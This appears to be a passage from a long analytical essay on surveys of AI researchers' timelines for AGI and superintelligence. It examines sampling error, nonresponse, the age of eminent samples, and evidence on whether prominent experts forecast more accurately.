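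A separate criticism was that the scenarios left no option for a panellist who expected almost no progress. Even "slow progress" included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. The author replied that the "best matching" wording covered slower worlds too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If panellists disagree that much about the present, some of the spread in their forecasts probably comes from how they read the scenarios rather than what they expect to happen.

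### The forecasts of 2026

A later question gives better evidence about timing because panellists gave a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a round held in April and May 2026, they estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen.

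The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost up to five times as much to run as a person doing the same work. (A footnote in the same article gives a different version, in which the system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.)

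The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happened, a median year of 2050. That year applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel does agree, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%. The same calculation for the other dates that the institute reports gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

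On these figures, the panel still expected AGI much later than the company leaders did. Its forecast was also no earlier than that of the broad 2023 survey, whose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI required machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's target was easier in those respects, and LEAP asked about it roughly two and a half years later. The difference may come from the economists and policy staff on the panel, the need for a majority to agree, or how the questions were asked. In any case, it doesn't support the idea that more prominent experts expect AGI sooner.

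The April round also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (electricity), and level 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

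The institute compared the same people's answers, so the change cannot be due to new respondents. The change was modest, though, since about three quarters of those who answered twice stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

LEAP has also asked directly about harm, which Etzioni did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. Far fewer expected a global catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimates for one caused by AI depended heavily on the pace of progress up to 2030:

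| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panellists thus thought that serious accidents or attacks were more likely than not, and that there was a small but real risk of something far worse. A poll that asked only whether AI was "a threat to humanity" would not have distinguished between the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) again contrasts the institute's experts with a company leader. It gives the experts' overall estimates of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and attributes to Dario Amodei of Anthropic an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Extinction would count as a catastrophe under the institute's definition, so someone who gives extinction a 25% chance must give catastrophe at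 least as much over the same period. The comparison therefore understates the gap between Amodei and the experts, if the attribution is right and the periods are similar.

The next round covered possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes forecasts that rapid progress would bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. The panel therefore associated rapid progress with greater benefits as well as higher estimates of catastrophe.

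Keeping the panel together will be difficult. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, though by only 4% between the second and third. Departures could affect the outcomes of some questions as well as the forecasts, because the panel's members will decide whether AGI exists. If the sceptics tire of monthly surveys sooner than the enthusiasts, a majority of those left could declare AGI's arrival some years earlier than the original panel would have.

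## Small numbers, missing answers and older cohorts

Readers who distrust polls of eminent researchers often object that 29 or 80 people are too few, and chance can indeed distort the results of such small polls. Two other problems may matter more, and a larger sample would not fix them. Most of the people invited to the two best-known polls never answered, and the honours and rankings that define eminence favour researchers who trained decades ago.

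### Margins of error

If luck alone decides who ends up in a sample, the result will still differ a little from what the whole group would have said. This difference is called sampling error, and pollsters usually report it as a 95% margin. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Of the 80 Fellows who answered Etzioni, 25% said "never", so the margin is:

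1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.095

That is 9.5 percentage points either way, or a range from 15.5% to 34.5%. The formula assumes that the 80 came from a very large population. In fact AAAI had asked only 193 people, so the 80 made up a good part of the whole group. Statisticians allow for this with a finite population correction, which multiplies the margin by:

√((193 − 80) ÷ (193 − 1)) ≈ 0.77

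The corrected margin of about 7 points applies to estimates of what those 193 Fellows thought, but the margin is 9.5 points if they are treated as typical of eminent AI researchers in general.

The Fellows' 25% for "never" is 8.5 points above the 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap that size.

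When nobody picks an answer, the formula gives a misleading margin of error of zero. None of the 80 Fellows who responded expected superintelligence within ten years, but if five of the 193 Fellows had expected it, a random sample of 80 would have included none of those five about 7% of the time.

A median needs a different method, based on ranks. Each person drawn at random from a large population has an even chance of giving a date earlier than the population's median. The number of people in a sample of 29 who do so therefore behaves like the number of heads in 29 coin tosses. Eight or fewer heads come up about 1.2% of the time, and so do eight or fewer tails. In the other 97.6% of cases, the population's median lies somewhere from the 9th to the 21st answer in date order. The 10th to the 20th would cover it only 94% of the time, just short of the usual standard. (For a reader interested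 only in the 100 authors on the list, the finite population correction makes the 10th to the 20th enough.)

Müller and Bostrom's paper does not list the TOP100 answers in order, but the group's median of 2050 and mean of 2072 allow a rough estimate of the 9th and 21st. If the waiting times from 2013 follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, those two answers would fall near 2035 and 2074. The true range could be much narrower if one or two extreme answers account for most of the gap between the mean and the median.

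The wider range includes both the AGI group's median of 2040 and the 2061 that Walsh's AI experts gave. The most cited authors may have disagreed with both groups, but 29 answers are weak evidence that they did.

### The Fellows who did not answer

These margins are calculated as if the people who replied were a random sample of those invited, but they chose whether to reply, and 113 of the 193 Fellows gave no answer. Twenty Fellows said "never". The share among all 193 could therefore be anywhere from about 10% (20 ÷ 193), if none of the 113 would have said "never", to about 69% (133 ÷ 193), if all of them would have.

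Because 59% of the Fellows did not answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 69%, depending on what they would have said.

Neither extreme is likely. If the missing Fellows were between half and twice as likely to say "never" as those who replied, the overall share would be between 18% and 40%, which is still a wider range than the 7-point margin gives.

Etzioni's main figure, the 92.5% who answered "more than 25 years" or "never", holds up better. Depending on how the 113 missing Fellows would have answered, the share among all 193 could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. It would be less than half only if at least 91 of the missing Fellows (81%) expected superintelligence within 25 years, compared with 7.5% of those who answered. Nonresponse therefore makes the exact percentage doubtful but gives little reason to doubt that most Fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years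 away, if it came at all.

It is hard to guess which way the missing answers would lean. Someone who thinks the subject is silly may ignore the email. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, said he would never think of answering Müller and Bostrom's survey. But Etzioni asked only one question, and a sceptic might have been glad to answer "never" when it took only ten seconds.

The TOP100's median has no such protection, because 71 of the 100 authors did not answer, and when more than half of a group is missing, the answers alone cannot limit its median. If all 71 would have given later dates than anyone who replied, the median for the full list would be later than every recorded answer, and if they would all have given earlier dates, it would be earlier than every recorded answer.

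### Why a larger sample would not help

Suppose AAAI had ten times as many Fellows, and Etzioni had heard from 800 of the 1,930 he asked, with 200 saying "never". The uncorrected margin of error would shrink from 9.5 points to 3. But the share of all Fellows who would say "never" could still be anywhere from 10% to 69%, because the same proportion would not have answered.

The table gives both figures for four surveys. The margins are for a result of 25% and leave out the finite population correction.

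| Survey | Answers | Margin of error | Range left open by missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 29 | 16 points | 71 points |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | 80 | 9.5 points | 59 points |
| Conference authors, 2016 | 352 | 4.5 points | 78 points |
| Authors from six venues, 2023 | 2,778 | 1.6 points | 85 points |

The largest survey has the smallest margin of error but the widest range of possible answers, while the Fellows poll has the narrowest range. A critic who rejects the Fellows poll and accepts the 2023 survey because of their sizes is therefore considering sampling error but not the error that missing answers could introduce.

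The broad surveys have better evidence about the people they missed. The invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most of those who declined could not have been put off by questions about extinction. Grace reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.

She also tested whether people who worry about AI had raised the results by taking part more often. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as all respondents. This is good evidence against that bias, since people with little interest in a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it. The comparison can't detect a bias that affects interested and uninterested people alike.

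AAAI publishes the year it elected each Fellow and, for most of them, the work it honoured, so Etzioni could easily have checked which kinds of Fellows replied. For example, sending a separate anonymous link to the Fellows elected in each decade would have shown whether older or newer Fellows replied more often. Müller and Bostrom knew which of the TOP100 had replied, but their paper does not compare the ages or citation counts of those who replied and those who did not.

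### What a follow-up can do

Checks of this kind compare people's characteristics, not their opinions. To learn what non-respondents think, a pollster has to get answers from some of them. The pollster can do this without a full second round by picking a small number of them at random and spending the time and money needed to reach every one.

Suppose Etzioni had chosen 30 of the 113 missing Fellows and telephoned them until all had answered, and 12 of them (40%) had said "never". He could then have assumed a similar share among all 113:

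(20 + 0.40 × 113) ÷ 193 ≈ 34%

The 95% margin on this estimate is about 9 points, which gives a range from 25% to 43%. Thirty extra answers would have narrowed the uncertainty from 59 points to 18 and shown that the published 25% was probably too low.

The method depends on getting answers from nearly everyone chosen. If only ten of the 30 had answered and four had said "never", the share of all 30 holding that view could be between 13% and 80%. The overall figure could then be between 18% and 57%, before allowing for sampling error. Müller and Bostrom's follow-up had this weakness, since only two of the 17 TOP100 members they approached replied.

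### Why eminent samples are older

Even if every Fellow had answered, most responses would have come from people with long careers. AAAI's ten-year rule excludes most newcomers, and Fellows keep the title for life. The association also elected far more Fellows a year in the programme's early years than it does now. Its public list has 275 Fellows elected from 1990 to 2016, not counting those who appear only in its memorial section. Of these, 142 (52%) joined in the first six years, about 24 a year, compared with about six a year after that.

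A Fellow elected in 1995 after ten years of work had been in the field for at least 31 years when Etzioni's poll took place. AAAI sent the poll to only 193 people, whose mix of election years may have differed from that of the full list of Fellows. But the list has only 133 Fellows elected from 1996 to 2016, so even if AAAI asked all of them, at least 60 of the 193 (31%) were elected by 1995.

The all-time citation counts behind the TOP100 favour older researchers too. A ranking based on recent papers would probably be younger, but perhaps not by much. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States from papers published between 2010 and 2021. It ranked people by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, and took the top 100 on each list. By 2022 about 61% of the men and 72% of the women were late in their careers or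 had retired. (The figure for women is shaky because there were only 14 of them.)

The choice of measure also affects how many of the people selected work in industry. Of the 100 most cited researchers in CSET's study, 61 had jobs in industry, although universities employed most of the 217 during the years studied. A recent citation ranking may therefore include older people who still work closely with new systems, whom a list of honours can miss. Geoff Hinton became an AAAI Fellow in 1990, but Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other pioneers of deep learning, did not become Fellows until 2020. David Silver of DeepMind, whom AAAI honoured partly for applying deep learning to games, became one in 2022. Etzioni's poll therefore could not have included Bengio, LeCun or Silver.

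Broad surveys of conference authors have the opposite problem. The median respondent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had a career of six years, starting around 2010. 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said the first. The typical respondent was comparing two periods of about three years, both during a boom. Someone with that experience might reasonably expect fast progress to continue, while a Fellow who started in 1980 would remember periods when progress slowed.

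### Age, training and past success

If older researchers do give different forecasts, they may have become more cautious as they aged and saw predictions fail, which would be an age effect. Or they may have formed their opinions early and largely kept them, which would be a cohort effect. Müller and Bostrom call 1972 and 1973 turning years for AI, because of Dreyfus's book on what computers can't do and the Lighthill report, a critical review of the field in Britain. A student who started just afterwards may have learned to distrust grand promises and may still distrust them.

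Institutions honour people who did well with the methods of their time, so polling eminent researchers adds a selection effect. AAAI's list gives a short reason for electing each of the 199 Fellows it includes from 1992 to 2016. Only four of the reasons mention neural networks or neural computation, while many mention planning, logic or knowledge representation. Some of the other Fellows probably worked on neural networks, since "machine learning" can cover them. The list also gives no reasons for Hinton and the others elected in 1990 and 1991. Even so, most of the 199 clearly did not earn the title for the methods that now dominate AI.

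It is less clear how this would affect their forecasts. A specialist in logic might think that neural networks lack something essential and expect advanced AI to take a long time. Another might see that a once unfashionable method has succeeded and conclude that the next surprise could come at any time. The year of election is also a poor guide to what a Fellow knows. Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum and Rodney Brooks all became Fellows in 1990, though they made their names with very different kinds of work.

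Opinions also differ widely within a generation. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, described in 1973 by Donald Michie, an AI pioneer who later became a Fellow. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

A single poll can't separate the effects of age and training, because everyone who was 65 in 2016 had also trained in roughly the same period. Repeated polls would help. Suppose that in 2016, 30% of Fellows aged about 65 said "never", compared with 15% of those aged about 45. When the younger group is polled again twenty years later, about 30% of them should say "never" if scepticism comes with age, but still about 15% if it comes from training.

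To test the selection effect, a poll would have to compare Fellows with researchers of the same age who trained in the same years but never received the honour. A gap between the two groups' answers would suggest that the people AAAI chooses differ from their peers. Comparing Fellows of the same generation who worked on neural networks with those who worked on logic would show whether the method mattered. Pollsters would need to record birth year, doctorate year and main methods, as well as country of study, because earlier surveys found a regional gap.

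They would also have to allow for news that changes everyone's mind at once. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in about fourteen months, too short a time for ageing to explain the change. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so even repeated polls can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and current events without a further assumption. A common one is that news shifts every generation's forecasts by the same amount, but this may be wrong if younger researchers follow new systems more closely.

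Earlier surveys found no clear link between seniority and forecasts, but they included too few respondents with careers as long as a typical Fellow's to show whether one exists.

### Choosing eminent people of different ages

A pollster can reduce the problem but not solve it. For the LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues first listed the 200 people with the most citations for AI papers published since 2012. They then made a second list of 100 people whose first paper had appeared within the previous 12 years, ranked by dividing each paper's citations by its age. A ten-year-old paper with 10,000 citations and a two-year-old paper with 2,000 therefore counted equally, at 1,000 a year. Researchers could also qualify through top-rated conference papers, which let young researchers in before their work had been widely cited.

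Panel members were 37 years old on average, compared with 40 for the target group. Murphy and colleagues used weights to bring the average up to 40. An overall average can still hide a divide between generations, so such a panel is most useful if the pollster also reports each age group's forecasts. Etzioni could have done this with two more questions, one about the year of a Fellow's doctorate and one about the field.

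### Expertise against numbers

Defenders of elite samples can accept all this and still argue that better judgement makes up for smaller numbers. The argument is sound in principle, and a standard formula shows how much better the judgement would have to be. If a pollster averages the answers of *n* people, the typical error in the result is:

error² = bias² + variance ÷ n

Bias here means how far the whole group's average opinion is from the truth. Variance is the square of the spread in individual answers. A larger sample reduces the error from variance but not the bias.

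If individual answers have a spread of 20 years, the standard error (the error due to chance) is 20 ÷ √29 ≈ 3.7 years for a sample the size of the TOP100. For the 352 conference authors of 2016, it is 20 ÷ √352 ≈ 1.1 years. If conference authors as a group are wrong by 10 years, the total error of their poll is √(10² + 1.1²), or just over 10 years. The poll of 29 would have the same total error if eminent researchers as a group were wrong by 9.3 years. The larger poll's advantage of having twelve times as many people would therefore be cancelled out if eminent researchers were more accurate as a group by about eight months.

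The spread may be more than 20 years, however. The TOP100's standard deviation of 110 years gives their mean a standard error of about 20 years, although a few very late dates may account for most of that deviation. If their answers followed the lognormal curve used earlier, their median would be about as uncertain as a mean with a spread of 45 years. The table shows how accurate the eminent group would have to be for 29 of its members to do as well as 352 conference authors under each assumption.

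| Bias of the broad group | Largest bias allowed for the eminent group (spread of 20 years) | Largest bias allowed for the eminent group (spread of 45 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5 years | Cannot match |
| 10 years | 9.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 20 years | 19.7 years | 18.3 years |
| 30 years | 29.8 years | 28.9 years |

Sample size matters a great deal if the broad group is nearly right, but hardly at all if it is badly wrong. The published surveys suggest that some groups have been wrong by quite a lot. The forecasts of 2060 and 2047 can't both be correct, so at least one is off by 6.5 years or more. In 2023, respondents put HLMI either 17 or 34 years away depending on which form of the question they received, so at least one of those answers is off by 8.5 years or more. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band around their 2023 forecast reflects a larger sample, not greater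 agreement among respondents.

The same calculation can count against elite samples. If eminent researchers have even a slightly larger bias than others, because of their age or the methods they know best, a poll of them will have both more bias and more noise. Critics and defenders should therefore argue mainly about which group has the smaller bias, which the formula can't determine, and much less about whether 29 is a large enough number.

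### When researchers share the same opinions

The benefit of polling more people also depends on their making different mistakes. Errors partly cancel out when one researcher guesses too early and another too late, but asking a second researcher adds little if both believed the same article. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever people make them. Polling thousands of people with that habit would produce no more accurate a forecast than polling a few dozen.

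Statisticians describe this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For a spread of 20 years, the standard error becomes:

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

This is another way of describing shared bias, since asking more people does not shrink an error they all make. The last two columns below show how many fully independent people would give the same accuracy.

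| Correlation | Standard error, 29 people | Standard error, 352 people | 29 people are worth | 352 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 years | 1.1 years | 29 | 352 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 years | 6.4 years | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 11.4 years | 11.0 years | 3.1 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 removes most of the larger survey's advantage. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for long-range AI forecasts, because that would require many such forecasts with known outcomes. But there are reasons to expect some correlation in both kinds of sample.

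Eminent researchers often work in the same places. CSET found that 62% of its 217 leading researchers had worked at one of ten institutions, and that Google and Microsoft had employed about a quarter of them. Current AAAI Fellows choose the new ones, and may prefer people whose work resembles their own. In the broad surveys, several coauthors of a paper could receive invitations, including a student and the supervisor who had shaped that student's expectations. The 13-year change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023 also suggests that many respondents were reacting to the same events.

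An elite sample provides less information if its members' answers are more closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 among eminent researchers and 0.1 among conference authors, the 29 eminent researchers would be equivalent to about three independent respondents and the 352 conference authors to about ten. Eminent researchers' answers could also be less correlated than conference authors', since Fellows who built careers on planning, vision and logic may disagree more than young authors who all train neural networks.

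Pollsters can gain more by asking a different kind of person than by asking more of the same kind. Suppose individual errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a group of 29 eminent researchers and within a group of 352 conference authors, but the errors of the two groups are unrelated. Averaging the two groups' results would give a standard error of about 8 years, while polling only conference authors could never reduce it below 11, however many were asked. The real gain would be smaller, because the two groups share teachers, papers and news.

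## Whether eminent people forecast better

If eminent researchers forecast more accurately as a group, a pollster has good reason to prefer 29 of them to several hundred ordinary ones. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but researchers in other fields have tested experts of different standing on questions with known answers, and events have begun to settle some forecasts about AI.

### Status and accuracy in the life sciences

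*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested the common belief that more experienced and better regarded experts give more accurate answers. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology answered questions. Some were near-novices, while others had up to 50 years of experience or 270 publications.

Participants first described their careers to the group, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in the coming test. The team measured each person's status as the average rating from their colleagues. Status closely matched people's ratings of themselves, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). People with more years of experience also had higher status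 in every workshop.

Each group then answered five to ten factual questions from its own field. The team took the questions from sources such as unpublished results and regulatory databases. Participants answered alone, saw everyone's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and answered again. The table shows how strongly status was associated with accuracy. A positive number means that people with higher status were closer to the truth. The paper uses the opposite signs because it measures error. The last row is a weighted average calculated from the other rows.

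| Workshop | People | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | +0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | +0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.19 | +0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | +0.31 | +0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | +0.37 | +0.33 |
| Combined | 117 | +0.19 | +0.18 |

None of the correlations for single workshops is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. However, the groups were too small to detect any but a strong relationship. A correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant with 25 people, and about 0.55 with 13. When the workshops are combined, high-status people seem to have a weak advantage, with a 95% interval for the correlation from just below zero to about 0.37.

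An advantage that small would be of little use in choosing an adviser. With a correlation of 0.19, the higher-status of two randomly chosen people would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since a test of five to ten questions measures accuracy only roughly. It would still be far weaker than the participants' confident agreement about who the best experts were.

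Averaging the group's answers worked better than picking the person with the highest status. After discussion, the average was about as accurate as that person's answer or more accurate, except in one workshop, where the top-rated participant did slightly better.

### Academic rank and predictions of experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, set a task closer to forecasting than the workshop questions, which were about facts that somebody already knew. They had nearly 10,000 online workers do a simple task under 18 different conditions, such as different rates of pay or comparisons with other workers. They then invited 314 economists and psychologists, found through behavioural science conferences, to predict the results. The experts saw how much effort the workers had made under three of the conditions and estimated it for the other 15. Of those invited,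 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Experts who had published on the motive tested in a condition predicted its result no better than anyone else. The 147 economics PhD students who made the same forecasts were at least as accurate as the academics.

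Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, MBA students were significantly less accurate, and online workers were much worse. Accuracy therefore improved with knowledge of the subject up to about the level of a PhD student, beyond which rank and reputation added nothing. If AI forecasting follows the same pattern, polling only eminent researchers will not make the forecasts more accurate.

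Even the experts' advantage over the public depended on how DellaVigna and Pope measured accuracy. The experts were better at estimating how much effort each condition would produce, but undergraduates, MBA students and online workers ranked the conditions just as well. Any of these groups could therefore have helped a policymaker who only wanted to know which scheme would work best.

When DellaVigna and Pope asked experts how accurate different groups would be, the experts wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to do significantly better and PhD students to do worse. Burgman's participants had made a similar mistake about status. Etzioni's belief that leading researchers are "the people who should really know" is thus common among experts, but their agreement is poor evidence that it is true.

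Here too, averaging made more difference than seniority. The typical individual forecast was off by 8% of the average score, but the average of all 208 was off by only 5% and beat 96% of the individuals. The rule that error² = bias² + variance ÷ *n* gives a rough idea of how many people a pollster needs. If the experts shared an error of 5%, their individual differences account for the remaining 8² − 5² = 39. The expected error for five experts is then:

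√(25 + 39 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.7%

The figure for 29 experts is about 5.1%, an approximation that treats average errors as standard deviations. On a task like this one, a sample the size of the TOP100 would be large enough, but choosing its members by citations would not make it more accurate.

DellaVigna and Pope found that they could choose better forecasters by testing them. They used measures such as confidence and accuracy on one of the conditions to pick the top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students. On the remaining conditions, these students were 15% more accurate than the academic experts. The same method improved accuracy much less among the academics.

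### From short tests to forecasts of decades

Eminence may help even less with long-range forecasts of AI. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn within days whether they were right. A researcher who predicted in 1980 what machines would do by 2010 had to wait thirty years to find out, and by then the methods had changed. Someone with a long career in AI gets plenty of feedback on which experiments work, but very little on long-range forecasts.

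But these tests may understate what eminent AI researchers know. Anyone who has worked for pay has some idea of how people respond to incentives, so a professor of economics had only a limited advantage in predicting the experiment. Judging whether an AI training method will run into a fundamental obstacle takes technical knowledge that few people have. The two studies give good reason not to assume that eminent people forecast more accurately, but they don't rule out an advantage on harder technical questions.

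Accuracy over one year doesn't guarantee accuracy over five, either. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was that the best AI system would score 40% on it by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The same respondents' forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low, but most of their other forecasts were fairly close. Prominent experts who made longer-range forecasts for FrontierMath in the same year did much worse.

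### Prominent experts and the progress in mathematics

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of prominent experts, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, which exclude the hardest problems.

According to Todd, models had reached 94% by September 2026. He does not name the tier, but he compares the figure with his own answer to LEAP's question, so he presumably means the same set of problems. Because a record score can't fall, roughly three quarters of the experts' forecasts were already too low with more than three years to go, though the experts were still closer than the public.

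Some of the other quarter probably underestimated the pace of progress too. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 97% for 2030, among the most optimistic forecasts. But he expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and models had passed that by the end of 2025.

Forecasters should expect results to exceed their median forecast about half the time, so one such result is not a failure, but the errors Todd describes mostly went in one direction. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, and models reached 53% a year before that. He attributes part of his error to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. Knowing more about AI might not have settled that doubt.

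The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems was better. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

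The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50%. But the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave forecasts above 81% and would score less than 0.04, while another quarter gave forecasts below 30% and would score more than 0.49.

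The score gives the panel no penalty for expecting the event much later. Suppose the median expert thought the chance was the same every year for 15 years. The chance of success in the first 15 months would then be:

1 − 0.4^(1.25 ÷ 15) ≈ 7%

Most experts probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, and if so, they would have put it even lower for those first months. Todd's own estimate, which he calls "woefully off", was 7% by December 2027.

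Ordinary published researchers seem to have been less accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 authors from top AI conferences, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. The LEAP experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 was much closer to what happened. This is the most suggestive evidence that prominent experts forecast better, but the two surveys also differed in other ways. LEAP asked its question at least six months later, during a period of rapid progress, and counted substantial help as well as a full solution. Its panel also included economists and policy specialists.

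Small differences in the criteria can even change whether the event counts as having happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The 17 people who answered gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof satisfies LEAP's wording but would not satisfy Metaculus', because he and Claude worked together.

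Prominent individuals also disagreed, so readers could not rely on prominence alone to choose a forecast. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who, in July 2025, predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### The Fellows' answers ten years on

None of the 80 Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. That counts in their favour, particularly against anyone who predicted superintelligence by 2026. But because all the Fellows were right, we can't tell from this result which of them forecast better, and Etzioni did not ask a group of less eminent researchers the same question.

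The earliest dates in the other surveys don't show whether eminent people forecast better either. Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave HLMI a 10% chance by dates from 2020 to 2024, and the conference authors surveyed in 2016 gave a stricter version of it the same chance within nine years. All those dates have passed without HLMI, as each group thought 90% likely. Every forecast therefore has the same Brier score of 0.01, whether it came from the most cited authors or from members of a Greek professional association.

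Only six Fellows (7.5%) chose the next period in the poll, which ends in March 2041, and they may still be right. The other 74 would not necessarily be wrong if human-level AI arrived by 2029, as some company leaders expect, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence.

The TOP100's answers give a rough idea of how much that difference matters. Suppose human-level AI arrives in early 2029, leaving 12 years before the period ends. If the chance of superintelligence rises evenly between the group's medians of 5% within 2 years of HLMI and 50% within 30, the figure for 12 years is:

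5% + (10 ÷ 28) × 45% ≈ 21%

The same calculation for the more enthusiastic AGI group gives 42%. Someone could therefore accept the company leaders' dates for human-level AI and still think, as most of the Fellows did, that superintelligence would probably not arrive until after March 2041. But leaders who expect AI to be superhuman at nearly everything by 2029 directly contradict the 74.

Todd thinks AI may already have surpassed human-level problem solving in mathematics. No Fellow had an opportunity to predict this, because Etzioni's single question covered practically every field at once. If Etzioni had asked about mathematics alone, he could have scored some answers by now. With the question he did ask, he could score the six Fellows in 2041, but he could never confirm that the 20 who answered "never" were right.

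### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they earned the title through accurate forecasts rather than through a reputation in a field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

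The groups were not equally accurate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
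| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the specialists were less surprised each time. This suggests that knowing a field gives forecasters an advantage even over people with an excellent general forecasting record. But the four results are not independent tests, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. Someone who was more optimistic about AI would have done better on all four without understanding it any better.

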